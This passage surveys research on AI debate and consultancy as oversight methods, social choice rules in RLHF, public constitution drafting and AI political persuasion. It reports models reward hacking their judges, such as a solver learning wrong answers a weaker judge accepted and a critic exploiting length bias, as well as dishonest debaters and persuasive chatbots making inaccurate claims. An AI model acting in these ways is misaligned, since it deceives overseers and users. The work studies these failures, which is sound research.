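Each extra round carried a penalty, so a judge who was 90% sure should have requested another only if it was likely to make them about 92% sure. A debater's score was the logarithm of the final probability the judge gave to their answer. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, which could have given them away, so the judge saw the two statements only when both were ready. Irving and Askell had warned about this kind of giveaway in 2019.

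Nineteen people employed by NYU served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debating team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. The Schmidts, Open Philanthropy and the National Science Foundation funded the study. OpenAI contributed credits and access to a version of GPT-4 that could process a whole story at once, which the researchers used as a debater in some sessions.

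In consultancy, the comparison condition, the judge talks to a single consultant, who has a 50% chance of being assigned to argue for the wrong answer. The consultant gets twice as much space as a debater, so that the judge can read as much per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater deals with one system and can't check its claims. The table gives the share of sessions in which the judge chose correctly.

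| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

With human debaters, judges' accuracy in debate came fairly close to 92.5%, which the researchers estimated was the highest possible because some questions were flawed. The consultancy judges looked even worse on the scoring rule, averaging −1.24, while a judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1. They were often confident and wrong, and they lost points for using more rounds.

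Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of all the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a lying consultant. Ought's judges had made the same kind of mistake. Mistakes in the debates most often involved inattention by the honest debater or the judge. In 46% of them the honest debater hadn't used important evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument.

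The ten-point advantage is uncertain because, with this many sessions, the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. The researchers began the debates in February 2023 but didn't develop consultancy until June, by which time some participants had left and others had joined. After they adjusted for who was judging, the difference was still statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.0487, where 0.05 is the usual limit).

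Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing, apparently because GPT-4 was bad at making wrong answers convincing. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues concluded that debate works better and consultancy works worse as the arguers become more skilled. That would be very encouraging for debate, but the conclusion rests on comparing one model with one group of people, and neither change is significant by itself.

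Irving and Askell had hoped to find "superjudges". The two best judges at NYU were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, but among 19 judges, one or two perfect records could easily be luck. If each of the two judged 18 debates and had only average ability, each had about a 4% chance of a perfect record.

### Why results differ by task

Michael and colleagues suggested several reasons why debate had helped in 2023 but not in 2022. In 2023, judges could continue the debate for as long as they wanted and ask questions, and they couldn't skim the story. Later experiments suggest that preventing judges from skimming the story mattered most.

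In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in the hidden-passage task. The team combined university and company researchers, including Bowman and Ethan Perez, who had also worked on the one-turn study at NYU. Human judges answered correctly up to 88% of the time, and making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. But Elasky and colleagues, reviewing these studies, point out that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the passage, so at least some of the benefit comes from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from the judge getting better at checking an argument.

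Two of the NYU researchers later helped measure how much the exchange between debaters matters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models by having them debate copies of themselves, and compared debate with setups that used one consultant or two. The two consultants argued for opposite answers without responding to each other.

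| What the judge read | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 82.5% correct | 65.7% correct |
| Two separate consultants | 82.2% correct | 62.0% correct |
| One consultant | 73.5% correct | 56.7% correct |

Reading a case for each answer produced nearly all the benefit on the easier questions, while the exchange accounted for perhaps 4 of the 9 points on the harder ones. Judges were equally accurate after one round and after two. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and in a preliminary test with models, letting the judge ask questions did not help significantly. This evidence mostly concerns AI systems, and people may get more from asking questions because they can say what has confused them.

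Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. All of them were at Google DeepMind, and one, Noah Goodman, is also the Stanford professor with links to Ought. They used weaker models instead of human judges, which let them cover many more tasks than a study with people could. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly chosen answer. But on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate was hardly better than letting the judge answer alone, and it could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters.

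In the hidden-passage task, a debater can settle the question by quoting a sentence that the judge knows to be genuine. In a mathematics problem, the judge already has all the information, so the debater can only point out a mistake, and the judge has to understand why it is one. The hidden-passage task is a fair model of a case in which an AI system has read a thousand documents and its supervisor has read none. It is a much weaker model of cases in which the system reasons better than the supervisor, which is where obfuscated arguments had troubled OpenAI's team. Michael and colleagues didn't find such arguments to be a significant problem, but a dishonest debater has less opportunity to use them when a short quotation can settle the question.

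### Judges who already have opinions

People judging real questions have opinions about them, and psychologists would expect belief bias to affect their judgements. NYU's judges had no such opinions because they hadn't read the stories being debated. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on statements about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The team was based at the University of California, Los Angeles, and seven other institutions, including Google and Scale AI, where Julian Michael now worked. DARPA, a US defence research agency, provided part of the funding, and OpenAI and the Qatar Computing Research Institute gave credits for using models.

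Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people on Prolific and selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. They used six of the nine criteria in Irving and Askell's essay to choose 121 claims that scientific papers had settled. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim for three rounds, or one copy acted as a consultant. Judges gave a verdict before and after the debate or consultation, so each person's earlier opinion served as a baseline.

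Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after consultancies. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy by about 15 points for judges with mainstream views and 5 points for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues describe the sceptics' gap as not statistically significant in the main text (p = 0.2) but as significant in a figure caption. They stress that debate helped mainstream judges most, but their direct test of whether the two groups differed was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

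Their data also show how much the result depends on making the consultant lie half the time. By their breakdown of the sessions, judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth, but only 37% of the time when it didn't. If a consultant is right in a share *q* of cases, the judge's expected accuracy is therefore:

0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*)

This reaches debate's 70% when *q* is about 0.7, so on these claims debate would beat a single adviser only if the adviser were wrong more than about three times in ten. The same calculation with NYU's figures gives a threshold of about one time in seven, which is more favourable to debate. Both estimates assume that judges would not trust an adviser more if it were usually right.

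This matters because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. Most chatbots are probably right more than 70% of the time on the questions people ask them. Elasky and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the consultant defend its own answer. Still, a consultant that lies half the time is a sensible test if the worry is a system that has learned to persuade, since nobody would know how often that system was wrong.

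### Debate as a training signal

Training a model takes far more verdicts than people can provide, so recent work has focused on using models as judges. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues, two of whom work at the research company Palaestra, asked whether debate would improve a weak judge's verdicts for use in training. One model answered a coding or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. They compared this with consultancy, which had no critic.

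Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three out of five pairings of strong and weak models, and made no difference in the other two. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Debate helped mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers, which is the more harmful error in training because it rewards the model for being wrong. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objection without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues didn't train any model on the verdicts.

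For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In reward hacking, a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes. RLAIF is the version of RLHF in which an AI system does the rating. In debate training, the model being trained also played a critic. The judge voted eight times on each answer. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

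Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and then stayed close to its peak. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%. The two-point improvement is modest, but the stability is valuable because a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

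The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won nearly every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words solved this but prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead models to hack the judge unless developers add a restriction of this kind. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

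This is the best evidence so far that debate can improve training, but no humans judged the debates. A length limit corrects a weakness of one Gemini model, but people have different weaknesses, and finding them requires experiments with human judges.

### The same debates before people and models

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reported experiments on debate with both human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The team came mainly from Argentine institutions, led by the University of Buenos Aires, with other members in Italy, Spain and France. A Brazilian centre for AI governance and the Kairos Pathfinder Program paid for the work, and the team received credits for Anthropic's models through a prize.

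The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments. For example, a participant might first say whether humans had ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues used this answer to get similar numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs. The participant then chose between two specific statements: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which is true, or that it funded some exploratory research and decided that such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the question for three rounds, and the participant chose again. Each person saw only one debate, so no debate could affect their judgement of another.

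| Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| 92 people, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| 80 people, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| 89 people, debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The project had 507 human participants, but the main result comes from 92 of them. Nineteen changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four changed the other way. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.028), and the true gain is probably between 7 and 26 percentage points. But only 53 of the 92 (57.6%) ended with the right answer, which isn't reliably better than tossing a coin. The gain looks large partly because fewer than half the group started with the right answer. The false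 statements were plausible, and many participants held the wrong general belief.

The comparison with consultancy is weaker. The consultancy group happened to start ten points higher, and 48 of its 80 members held the right general belief, compared with 47 of 92 in the debate group, so it had less room to improve. The groups' final scores differ by nine points, which could be due to chance. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 but didn't improve their accuracy. The researchers recruited about 690 people and dropped roughly a quarter, some for failing an attention check or rushing, and others at random to balance the groups.

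Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions. For example, someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might judge a statement about an aircraft accident in 2000. The 89 people who answered related questions were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction). The argument for transfer is that people who answered the question that had just been debated did almost the same, at 57.6%. But the difference between the two figures is uncertain by about 15 points in one direction and 13 in the other, so most of the benefit could have disappeared without the researchers detecting it. They would have needed around 270 people to have a good chance of telling 58.4% from 50%. The claim may be true, and it would be important if it were, because nobody can hold a debate about every question a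 judge will face.

Irving and Askell had asked whether judges do better in teams. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues put individual answers into groups of three and weighted each vote by the person's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest accuracy people reached in the study. When judges discussed a debate together, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, though they became more confident. If this holds up, a developer should collect several independent verdicts rather than pay judges to discuss the debate.

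The paper's title understates how well the models did. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and the decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. When the researchers instructed models to begin with particular beliefs, half of which were wrong, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved significantly. The small open models, however, got worse or stayed about the same. Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models had little to gain because they had already learned most of these facts in training. The tasks were in effect different, because people were learning something new while the models were deciding whether to abandon what they knew.

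The human judges' improvement is slightly surprising, because they had no highlighted quotations and either copy of Claude could have invented its evidence. The true side may have had an advantage because its claims fitted things that people half remembered, such as Concorde. Or Claude may argue less well for falsehoods, as GPT-4 did at NYU, which would make debate look better than it is. Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters helped judges is somewhat reassuring, but none of the people in these studies judged debaters that a developer had trained to win. Kenton and colleagues' critic did have that training, and it targeted its judge's weakness.

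### What each side contributed

University researchers supplied most of the experimental design. The NYU group introduced consultancy as a baseline and recruited debaters who already knew how to argue for positions they didn't hold, a skill OpenAI's team had to learn through practice. Rahman and colleagues, and later Carro and colleagues, measured beliefs before the debates to separate what people learned from a debate from what they already thought. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to get from their first pilots to final results, and still couldn't control every variable.

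AI companies mainly supplied models. OpenAI's credits let researchers compare human debaters with GPT-4, and Google DeepMind could train a Gemini model against a judge because it owned the model. Samsung and Apple helped fund the one-turn study, but most of the money for the university experiments came from philanthropists and public funders.

Much of the collaboration on debate between universities and AI laboratories consisted of people who knew each other reading drafts and changing jobs. Bowman held posts at NYU and Anthropic at the same time, and Michael went from NYU to Scale AI. Irving, Christiano and Barnes, who had run OpenAI's debates, commented on a draft of the 2023 paper, as did three people who had worked on Khan and colleagues' study.

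None of these studies shows that the partnership made a difference, and none was designed to. The clearest change in results came between 2022 and 2023, within one university group, after the task changed. Google DeepMind produced two useful studies under its own name, and Carro and colleagues needed little from any company beyond access to its models. The obvious missing experiment would have people judge debaters trained to beat them. A company would have to train the debaters, and someone who knows how to run experiments on people would have to test the judges. This is a good reason for a partnership, though it isn't evidence that one would succeed.

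## Social choice theorists and the combining of human feedback

The debate experiments used questions that had a right answer. When raters disagree about taste or values, a developer who trains one reward model on all their comparisons combines them by some rule, even if nobody chose it. In 2023, alignment researchers and social choice theorists, who study such rules, began to examine the rule that RLHF uses.

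### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. With three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last.

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers. Fifty-five of them rank A first, B second and C third, and the other 45 rank B first, C second and A third. A beats B by 55 to 45 and beats C by the same margin, so A would win any head-to-head vote. But the Borda count gives a different result:

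A: 55 × 2 = 110 points

B: 55 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 145 points

C: 45 × 1 = 45 points

An answer's Borda points are the number of comparisons it wins. If every rater compares every pair, B wins 145 of its 200 comparisons and A wins 110. Training adjusts the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula until the formula predicts each answer's actual number of wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so B gets the highest score. The fitted scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C, and only the gaps between them matter. The reward model then predicts that 63% of raters would prefer B to A, but only 45% do. If the developer optimises the language model strongly for high scores, it will give answer B nearly every time.

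The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a score for each answer that training can set independently. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons and score every answer with one network, so they follow the Borda count only roughly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simplified reward model can rank one answer below another when every rater prefers the first. It also traces the mathematics behind the Borda result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

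Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training and discard the size of the majority as noise. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head comparisons they win. In the example, A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so this data-cleaning step changes the winner from B to A.

### What each rule keeps and loses

A third possibility is Nash learning, which does not use a reward model. It trains the language model so that, on average, raters would prefer its answers to those of any rival at least half the time. If no single answer beats all the others, the model learns to give a mixture of answers.

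| Rule | Winner in the example | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | B | Favours answers that most people find acceptable | May reject an answer that beats every rival |
| Copeland rule | A | Chooses an answer that beats every rival, if there is one | Ignores the size of each majority |
| Nash learning | A | Does the same, and exact copies of an answer don't affect the result | May choose an answer that nearly half the raters rank last |

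There is a good case for B, since everyone ranks it first or second while 45 people put A last. But B wins only because C is there. Without C, A would beat B by 55 to 45, even though nobody ranks C above B. Social choice theorists would call C a clone of B because no rater puts A between them. C might be just a clumsier paraphrase of B. Chatbots produce paraphrases all the time, so the winner can depend on how many versions of an answer happened to be in the sample. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near neighbours. The developer has to decide when two answers count as near, and its guarantee requires raters to be almost indifferent between near-copies, which they aren't here.

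All three rules also ignore how strongly people feel. If the 55 barely distinguish A from B while the 45 detest A, B does more good overall. If the 55 find B almost useless while the 45 like all three answers, A does more good. The rankings are identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Their mild preference outweighs the large benefit to the few who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

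Collecting slightly more information could help. According to Halpern and colleagues, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can, under certain assumptions, reveal which types of people are in the population. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong the preference is.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range is a sign of disagreement. They tested it on a public Anthropic dataset in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The new model did so for only 13.4% when it used the bottom of each answer's range, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Using the average score instead raised the failure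 rate to 32.1%, so the improvement came from using the bottom of the range. They didn't train a chatbot with these reward models.

### A workshop in Berkeley

In the month this paper appeared, social choice theorists and AI researchers met for three days at the University of California, Berkeley. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer organised the workshop, SC4AI, with Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday. The 27 participants included Nathan Lambert, voting theorists, and Anca Dragan, who worked on Google's Gemini models. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the workshop.

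In *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment*, a 2024 post in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert admitted that "I had no idea there were entire subfields of economics" devoted to some of the core problems of RLHF, despite having co-written a paper on its history. Lambert had accepted an invitation to an event partly because some scientists worth talking to would be there, and came away "totally humbled". Most engineers working on reward models had probably missed this work too, since someone so central to the subject had.

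The workshop led to a position paper by twelve people. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose their rule openly and draw on social choice theory to do it. They also want developers to consider who gives feedback and in what form, and suggest borrowing methods for selecting representative citizens' assemblies. Their proposals for combining feedback change RLHF to different degrees:

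- Several people rank the same answers, and a voting rule combines their rankings before the reward model sees them.
- A model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. The developer then simulates a representative population and combines the predicted ratings.
- The chatbot generates many candidate answers whenever somebody asks a question, and a simulated population votes on which one to give. The vote could also pick several answers, which the chatbot would present as a list.

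A 2022 system called jury learning had already used an approach similar to the second proposal. As Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Human-AI Alignment*, the user specifies a jury, for example by age and politics, and the system predicts how each juror would classify an online comment. In a field test, the juries that people chose changed 14% of a standard system's classifications, mostly on divisive subjects such as racism.

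Conitzer and colleagues give no experimental results for their proposals, but they do give an example in which 23 voters rank three options and three well-known voting rules each pick a different winner. Social choice theory can show a developer which desirable properties each rule fails to satisfy, but the developer still has to decide which failures are acceptable.

Most of the twelve researchers worked at universities, but one was at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and another at EleutherAI, an open research group. None listed a leading AI company as an employer. The paper was easy to write because it needed no company's data or models, but no company had committed to trying its ideas.

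### Asking the public for a constitution

Anthropic had by then run a project that gave the public a vote on the rules for a model. Anthropic's constitutional AI method trains a model partly on an AI system's judgements of which of two answers better fits a written principle. The company's employees had written the list of principles, called a constitution, for its model Claude. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, saw written principles as a way for the public to steer a model directly. In 2023 the two organisations asked roughly 1,000 American adults to help draft a new constitution.

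*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. A survey company recruited 1,002 people to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, though not by race. Only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI could take part, because participants in an earlier trial had been confused. Participants voted on each other's short statements on a website called Polis, and could add their own after voting on at least 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or impossible to act on, which left 275.

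Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers then gave each statement a score:

group-aware consensus = (share of group 1 who agree) × (share of group 2 who agree)

The cut-off turned out to be 0.723. If 95% of one group and half of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.475 and fails, even if the first group is almost twice as large, as it was here, and 79% of all participants therefore agree. Statements in favour of putting the common good or individual liberty first failed because the two groups did not agree on them.

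*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring only partly addresses this objection. Either of the two groups can block a statement, but a small minority within one of them, such as people with a particular disability, cannot.

The public's constitution shared about half its concepts with Anthropic's. It put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions:

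| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |

The public model also showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, especially on disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. In a test based on opinion surveys, its answers matched those of every political group slightly less closely than the other model's did, apparently because it declined more often to give an opinion.

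The bias result is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of models, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet tested how closely such models follow each principle. Both models also trained on the same prompts, some of which may have had nothing to do with the public's concerns. Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, calls this "likely a mistake".

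Anthropic first published the results in October 2023, before the Berkeley workshop. The project drew more on experience of public consultation than on voting theory. It also depended heavily on the company. Early versions of the models replied to "hey" by apologising for harmful answers, because the training overemphasised harmlessness. The team doubted that it could have trained the models without working very closely with the people who invented the method.

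### Objections to voting on what a model should do

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved social choice theory's best-known result, which concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking. He wanted such a rule to place one option above another whenever everybody does, and to compare two options using only people's views of those two. With three or more options, the only rule that does this is to let one person decide everything. Conitzer and colleagues argue that a developer can give up the last condition, as the Borda count does when people's rankings of C affect the choice between A and B. Arrow's theorem is a reason to choose carefully which condition to drop, not a reason to avoid social choice theory, because a rule that nobody has examined also violates one of the conditions.

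Combining judgements can also produce contradictions. Suppose a model should give an answer only if it is both safe and helpful. One evaluator thinks an answer is safe but unhelpful, a second thinks it is helpful but unsafe, and a third thinks it is both safe and helpful. Most of the evaluators consider it safe and most consider it helpful, but most would withhold it. Conitzer and colleagues note that theorists have methods for these cases, such as choosing the consistent verdict closest to what the evaluators said.

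Raters may misreport their views to influence the result. In the example with 100 raters, the 55 who prefer A could pretend to rank C above B. A would still have 110 points, but C would rise to 100 and B would fall to 90, so A would win. Under every reasonable voting rule, raters can sometimes gain by misreporting. If people give scores, however, the developer can use the median. Suppose one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. By reporting 0, the first can lower the average from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. The median removes the incentive to misreport when raters care only about how close the result is to their own score. Paid crowd workers may not care enough about the result to manipulate it, but a public vote on how a popular chatbot behaves may well attract organised campaigns.

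A deeper objection is that rankings leave out people's reasons. Huang and colleagues contrast social choice with deliberative theory, which holds that people should discuss an issue and weigh each other's arguments. Polis is a compromise, since participants can propose statements but don't debate them. Conitzer and colleagues point out that social choice theory also covers approvals, grades and judgements, and suggest asking raters to justify their choices by citing principles from a list. They concede that people may not have stable preferences to report, and that "correcting" their answers could become an excuse for removing inconvenient ones. Developers can collect much richer feedback in these ways, but training on it still reduces people's reasons to a choice between answers.

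The disciplines also have trouble understanding each other. Conitzer and colleagues write that their agenda needs knowledge from "so far mostly disjoint communities". To a social choice theorist, a preference is usually a person's own ranking of outcomes, but in RLHF it may be a crowd worker's verdict on which answer better fits the company's instructions. An election has a short list of candidates, while a chatbot can give an almost unlimited number of answers, so its developer needs a rule that extends to answers nobody has rated. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment were varied, often shallow and sometimes missing, which made it hard for researchers to develop a shared view of the problem.

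Workshops can help with this, and some people already work in both fields, because computer scientists have held regular meetings on social choice since 2006. Translating between the fields in practice is harder. Participants in the Anthropic project wrote statements such as "AI should be respectful", and the researchers had to rewrite each one as an instruction for choosing between two answers. They also merged similar statements by hand so that ideas submitted by several people wouldn't get extra weight. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better, and wasn't sure it had made the right choice. A voting theorist could have explained the consequences of each option, but would have needed to know how the training worked.

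### Whether any laboratory changed its training

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the public constitution project, encouraging respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it published a new constitution. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), earlier versions listed standalone rules, while this one explains the reasons behind its principles. The company uses it to generate training examples and rank responses, so its wording affects the model. But the public can vote on short rules much more easily than on a long explanation. Anthropic says publishing the document lets people give useful feedback, but feedback gives them much less influence than a vote.

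OpenAI has also consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Mitchell Gordon, who led the work on jury learning and now works at both MIT and OpenAI, presented the project in Shen and colleagues' 2025 tutorial. Participants ranked answers and explained their choices. In one version, an AI system proposed changes to the document and kept those that made the document agree better with the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI system checked whether the participants' reasons supported them. Gordon listed legitimacy, sample size and the handling of disagreement among the unsolved problems.

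Both companies used public input to revise a written document, but neither project changed the rule that combines raters' comparisons in ordinary RLHF. Halpern and colleagues' June 2026 survey doesn't report that any company has replaced the rule because of this research, although one of its six authors works at Google Research. Companies publish little about how they process ratings, so one may have made such a change without announcing it.

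Academic interest has since grown. SC4AI met again in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the *Preliminary Programme for Thursday February 26* of the latest meeting, in Paris, lists a paper on applying social choice when a language model answers a question, much as Conitzer and colleagues had proposed. A company could test fairly cheaply whether the theory matters in practice by training two reward models on its existing comparisons, one with the full split of votes and one with only the majority's choice, and counting how often they rank answers differently. Academics can do this with public datasets, but only the companies know how much their raters disagree.

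## Two evaluation projects with university researchers: political persuasion and benchmark validity

Researchers don't need a company's private data to study how AI systems influence people's judgement. In December 2024, AISI and social scientists at four universities began testing how well chatbots could change people's political opinions, using models that anyone could download or pay to use. AISI staff also took part in a second project, led from the Oxford Internet Institute, on whether tests of language models measure what the tests' makers intend.

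### Measuring persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with UK adults on Prolific. Participants rated their agreement with statements about one political issue on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a language model instructed to persuade them, then rated the statements again. They could stop after two exchanges, but the average chat lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers measured persuasion, in points, by subtracting the control group's average final agreement with the model's position from that of the people it had tried to persuade.

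The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political positions. The researchers randomly assigned which model each person talked to, which of eight strategies it used and whether it had any information about them, so that they could estimate the effect of each. The preprint reports 76,977 participants, and AISI's announcement also says more than 76,000. In the version that *Science* accepted, Hackenburg and colleagues add that the 76,977 responses came from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once.

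Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics (LSE) and Kobi Hackenburg led the work together. Hackenburg led AISI's research on persuasion while completing a doctorate at Oxford, according to Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, an interview for a science prize. They designed the experiments with Luke Hewitt of Stanford, David Rand of MIT and Christopher Summerfield, who worked at both AISI and Oxford. Hackenburg, Hewitt and AISI's Sid Black trained the models, and Hackenburg, Tappin and Hewitt analysed the data. The UK's science department funded the study, the Leverhulme Trust gave Tappin a fellowship, and a government-funded supercomputer in Bristol provided computing power. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, call it a joint study. It was a much fuller partnership than Ought's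 review board or OpenAI's workshop, probably in part because two of the central people, Hackenburg and Summerfield, belonged to both AISI and Oxford.

### What made the models persuasive

The table shows how much each change added to a model's effect.

| Change | Added effect (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 | 6.1 |
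| Ten times as much computing power for the initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply, with open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same, with companies' own chatbots | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The small effect of personal information is perhaps the most surprising result, because many people had feared that AI systems would persuade voters by tailoring arguments to each one. Instructing models to use facts worked better than any other strategy. Models that listened first or appealed to the participant's moral values, as some successful human campaigners do, were less persuasive than models that were only instructed to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more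 persuasion.

Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, affected persuasiveness more than model size did. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The researchers attributed this to post-training because they believed the two versions were the same size, but they couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. With the reward model, an open model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

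About a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version with web search to rate their accuracy. It rated 81% as more accurate than not. But most changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by about 2 points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Models made about 22 claims per conversation in these cases, and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

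The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large open model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model trying to make many claims may run out of reliable facts and fall back on weaker ones. Accuracy and persuasion don't always conflict. Training open models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by about 5 points and made no clear difference to persuasion.

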